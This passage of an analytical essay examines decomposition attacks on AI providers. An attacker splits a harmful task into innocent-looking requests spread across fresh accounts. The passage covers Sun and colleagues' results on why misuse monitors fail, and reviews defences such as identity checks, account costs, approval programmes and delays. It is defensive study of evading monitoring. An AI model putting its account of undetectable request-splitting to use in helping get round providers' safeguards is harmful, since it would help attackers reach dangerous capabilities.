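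A provider with many tasks to protect does best to make one random choice for all of them, stopping either every task or none. If it chose separately for each task, an attacker who tried many would probably complete at least one.

In the data that Sun and colleagues collected, D is 1,998, out of 11,393 matched benign requests for the pieces of 91 programming tasks. The formula gives these results:

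| Matched benign requests refused | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1% (114 requests) | 94% |
| 8.8% (999 requests) | 50% |
| 17.5% (1,998 requests) | 0% |

At 1%, the result is hardly better than the 96% calculated earlier for a filter that can't tell the requests apart, so knowing exactly which piece each request supplies helps very little.

The formula protects every task equally. A provider that only wanted to stop as many tasks as possible could start with the tasks whose pieces few innocent people request. It could then stop a quarter of the 91 tasks by refusing 2.2% of the matched requests, but the rest would be unprotected.

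### What the missing evidence is worth

Sun and colleagues also tested trackers that record which pieces the provider has already released and refuse a request that would complete a task. These trackers recognised pieces without error and differed only in whose requests they counted together. Each of the attacker's requests came from a new account.

| Requests counted together | Attacks that succeeded | Matched benign requests refused |
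|---|---|---|
| Those from the same account | 100% | 0% |
| Those from all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Those whose answers reach the same person | 0% | 0% |

No real provider could run the tracker in the last row, because it uses the hidden list of who receives which answers. But it shows that having this list would be enough to stop attacks without reducing service to innocent users.

Realistic monitors did much worse. Sun and colleagues allowed them to refuse at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On the main set of test tasks, the best monitor that stayed within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed.

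Five of the eight scoring methods could distinguish requests for the relevant pieces from ordinary traffic, with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. But all eight did about as well as guessing, scoring between 0.49 and 0.54, when they had to distinguish the attacker's requests from innocent ones for the same pieces. Several had seemed able to do this at first, but only because every innocent request began with the same 162 characters of background text, which the researchers then deleted.

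### When innocent users are easy to recognise

The provider can distinguish innocent users from an attacker much more easily if the innocent users keep returning through the same accounts. The person who books the firm's travel may ask about trains every month, while the employee asks from an account that has never asked about them before. A cautious provider could refuse the first question about trains from each account and answer later ones. This rule would deny the employee the answer she needs, but would refuse the travel booker only once.

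Sun and colleagues found that, with innocent requests grouped this way, the provider could stop every one-attempt attack by refusing about 0.8% of matched requests, compared with 17.5% when every innocent user also arrived through a new account. They also tried 800 random groupings between these extremes. When the provider refused 1% of matched requests, the median attack success was 80%, and most results lay between 36% and 91%. How well a provider can stop attacks therefore depends heavily on the habits of its innocent users, which researchers outside the company can't observe.

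Repeated attempts remove this advantage. Nearly all of the rule's burden also falls on newcomers, such as the student on her first day at the firm.

### Doubts about the assumptions

The least certain assumption is that attack requests look just like innocent ones. Sun and colleagues built this into their test rather than observing it in real traffic. They took a fixed set of requests for each piece and rotated which one counted as the attacker's. This is a fair way to test what a monitor can do without other clues, but it can't show how often real attackers leave no clues. Someone who runs several accounts may use the same payment card, work at the same hours or have the same writing habits across them.

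The figure of 17.5% also comes from the test data, not from real users. If innocent people wanted all four pieces of a typical task equally often, protecting it would mean refusing a quarter of their requests. The share refused was lower in the test because some pieces had fewer innocent requests than others, but language models wrote those requests, so their frequencies are weak evidence of real demand. The share would fall further if tasks had pieces in common, since refusing one piece could then protect several tasks. It dropped to 13.4% when 80% of the pieces were shared.

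The tasks are synthetic programs, split into parts that a computer can test separately. A laboratory procedure may be harder to split this way, and its parts may be harder to put together. All the answers came from DeepSeek's service in July 2026, and another provider might refuse more of the parts.

The share of innocent requests refused also depends on which users the provider counts. In one of the simulations, matched requests made up only 0.061% of innocent traffic. A perfect tracker could then stop every attack while refusing about 0.016% of all innocent requests, or one in 6,500. But the same tracker would refuse about a quarter of the requests from people who needed those particular pieces. Sun and colleagues prefer to measure the refusal rate among these people, because adding unrelated users to the total lowers the rate without helping anyone who was refused.

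A provider might still accept that drawback in a few subjects where one successful attack could kill many people. Accepting it would be much harder to justify for ordinary programming.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the attacker can open new, unconnected accounts without spending any time or money. Opening a real account takes at least some time, and providers can make it slower or more expensive.

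### Why comparing accounts can still work

The clustering monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built succeeded without contradicting the theorem, because their attacks left evidence that the theorem assumes is missing. All the parts of an attack concerned the same target system, and the harmless conversations were ordinary programming and web browsing, not requests for the same pieces. When people tried to defeat the monitor, it flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions.

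Sun and colleagues tested an adapted version of this monitor, and it blocked nothing within their limits. That result is weak evidence about the original, because the adaptation used a much smaller model as its judge and gave the judge only the first 400 characters of each request. With the shared background text removed, the adapted monitor gave nearly every request the same score.

Comparing accounts is therefore worthwhile against attackers who leave traces, as those behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. But a provider can't use a high catch rate in tests with traces to estimate how many attacks it misses when attackers leave none.

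### Verified identity

To do better than the limit, a provider needs evidence from outside the requests. Sun and colleagues list several possible sources, including reliable links between accounts and controls on how people use the answers.

The most direct way to link accounts is to check who owns them. OpenAI may ask for a physical government ID, and possibly a selfie, before it gives access to certain models or features (*API Organization Verification*). Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Singh (2025) reported a looser earlier rule that let one ID verify a new organisation every 90 days, or about four a year.

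If the firm's assistant answered only verified staff, the employee's three questions would all go on one record. She could still ask two friends for help, but she would have to persuade them to make the requests under their own names. Verification also makes punishment more effective, since someone who loses an account can't easily return under another name.

Identity checks limit access for people who don't have the right documents. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries and refuses digital ones. Its staff can't overturn a failed check, although the person keeps the access they already had. Other people have the documents but don't want a company to connect their name with their questions. Someone who asks about an illness or a crime at work may have good reason to stay anonymous.

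Providers can reduce the loss of privacy from identity checks but not eliminate it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that apply to certain capabilities and form part of routine reviews. An outside company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this information but may have to disclose it in response to a valid legal demand.

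Checks on individuals are harder when users reach the model through another business. In *Beyond Training*, a review of how to govern AI systems in use, Ansari (2026) points out that software generates many of the requests providers receive. Identity checks designed for a few large customers who rent computers to train models are hard to apply to this traffic. Ansari also notes that monitoring each query intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

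OpenAI's partial solution is the safety identifier, a code that a business sends with each request to show which user made the request. OpenAI advises businesses to create the code by hashing the user's username or email address. Hashing turns the name or address into a string of characters that is the same each time, so OpenAI can link one user's requests without learning who the user is. For visitors who haven't logged in, the business can send a session code instead, which links only the requests from that session.

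If a business doesn't distinguish its users from one another, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation's access, instead of one user's, when it detects enough suspicious cybersecurity activity. Mistaken blocks on individuals can also last a long time. In its guidance on biology and chemistry checks for GPT-5, OpenAI said it could not unblock an individual identifier and told businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

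### A cost for new accounts

A provider can also discourage people from opening many accounts without learning exactly who they are. It can charge a fee, require a phone number or give new accounts less access until they have built up a history. OpenAI limits each phone number to three verifications for people who want an API key (*How many times can I use the same phone number*).

Such costs deter attacks that need hundreds of accounts much more than attacks that need a few. If a provider charged £5 for each new account, an attack using four accounts would cost £20, which would hardly matter to someone planning a serious crime. A million innocent users would pay £5 million between them. Some people could not afford the fee, and others would have no phone number of their own.

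Limits on volume have a similar weakness, because they would do little against an attack that needs only a handful of questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's safety policy, which promises caps on requests and identity checks for users who need a lot of output. It found little evidence that this developer's containment measures would be sufficient.

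### Permission for particular uses

A provider can also ask people what they need the answers for and approve them for that purpose. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through a programme called Daybreak. Approved users get fewer refusals, but only for work on systems they own or have permission to test. They may not resell the access or pass it on to customers.

The programme has two levels. Individuals can apply for the lower one, Daybreak Blue, if they have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key to sign in. Daybreak Red, which includes specialised cybersecurity models, is open only to approved organisations, with a few exceptions. Fortune (2026) reported that only certain partners would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

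As with randomised response, exempting approved users could greatly reduce the number of innocent requests refused. If approved users made 90% of the innocent requests for each piece in Sun's data, the provider could stop every task by refusing about 200 requests instead of 1,998. This assumes that no attacker gets approval and no approved user shares the answers.

Daybreak currently gives approved users more help, but it doesn't stop other users from getting answers to ordinary-looking questions. For instance, OpenAI lists secure code review and patching among the uses of its standard models. An attacker whose sub-questions are all permitted wouldn't need Daybreak approval. To defend against decomposition attacks by requiring approval, a provider would have to withhold some of the information that ordinary users can now get.

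*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which people could use the most capable systems only through a hosted service or an access agreement. Identity checks, logs and the power to withdraw access would make every use traceable to someone accountable. People without approval would lose access to these systems entirely, and approved users would have to let the provider keep records of sensitive work. Even Daybreak doesn't include an exemption from data retention by default.

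### Delayed answers

Delaying an answer gives a provider time to find out more before releasing it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that some answers may take longer while an automated check runs, and that the user may not get the answer at all. A notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

If an account sends many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra checks on every request that account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. Activity in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, can therefore slow down answers in ChatGPT, so a security researcher's work could delay answers to unrelated questions.

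Waiting doesn't help much unless new evidence arrives in the meantime. Sun and colleagues compared a perfect tracker that had to decide on each request immediately with the best possible decisions made after seeing all the requests. The tracker refused 22.4% of the matched benign requests, and the hindsight decisions still refused 17.1%. If the firm waited a day before answering the question about trains, it would gain more by checking with the travel office that somebody there had asked it. But the travel booker would also have to wait a day, and a colleague would learn what she had asked.

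### Control over where people use the answers

A provider could also try to stop the pieces from leaving its own systems. If users could run model-written code only on the provider's computers, they would have to assemble the program there too, and a monitor could examine the finished result. Similarly, the firm's assistant could fill in the insurance form and send it directly to the insurer, instead of telling a member of staff whether the site is on the coast.

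OpenAI's programming tool can run code in a restricted environment, but the company treats this as separate from the cybersecurity safeguards on its programming interface. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber have to register the internet addresses they send requests from. This requirement limits who can reach the model but doesn't control what they do with its answers.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, suggests that providers could restrict the riskiest models to secured terminals in controlled facilities. That would make it much harder to copy out a long program. But it would exclude nearly everyone who couldn't travel to such a facility, and it would require companies to bring confidential code into a place someone else monitors.

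Even a secured terminal offers little protection when the answer is a simple fact. The employee could read that the site has a rail link, remember it and leave.
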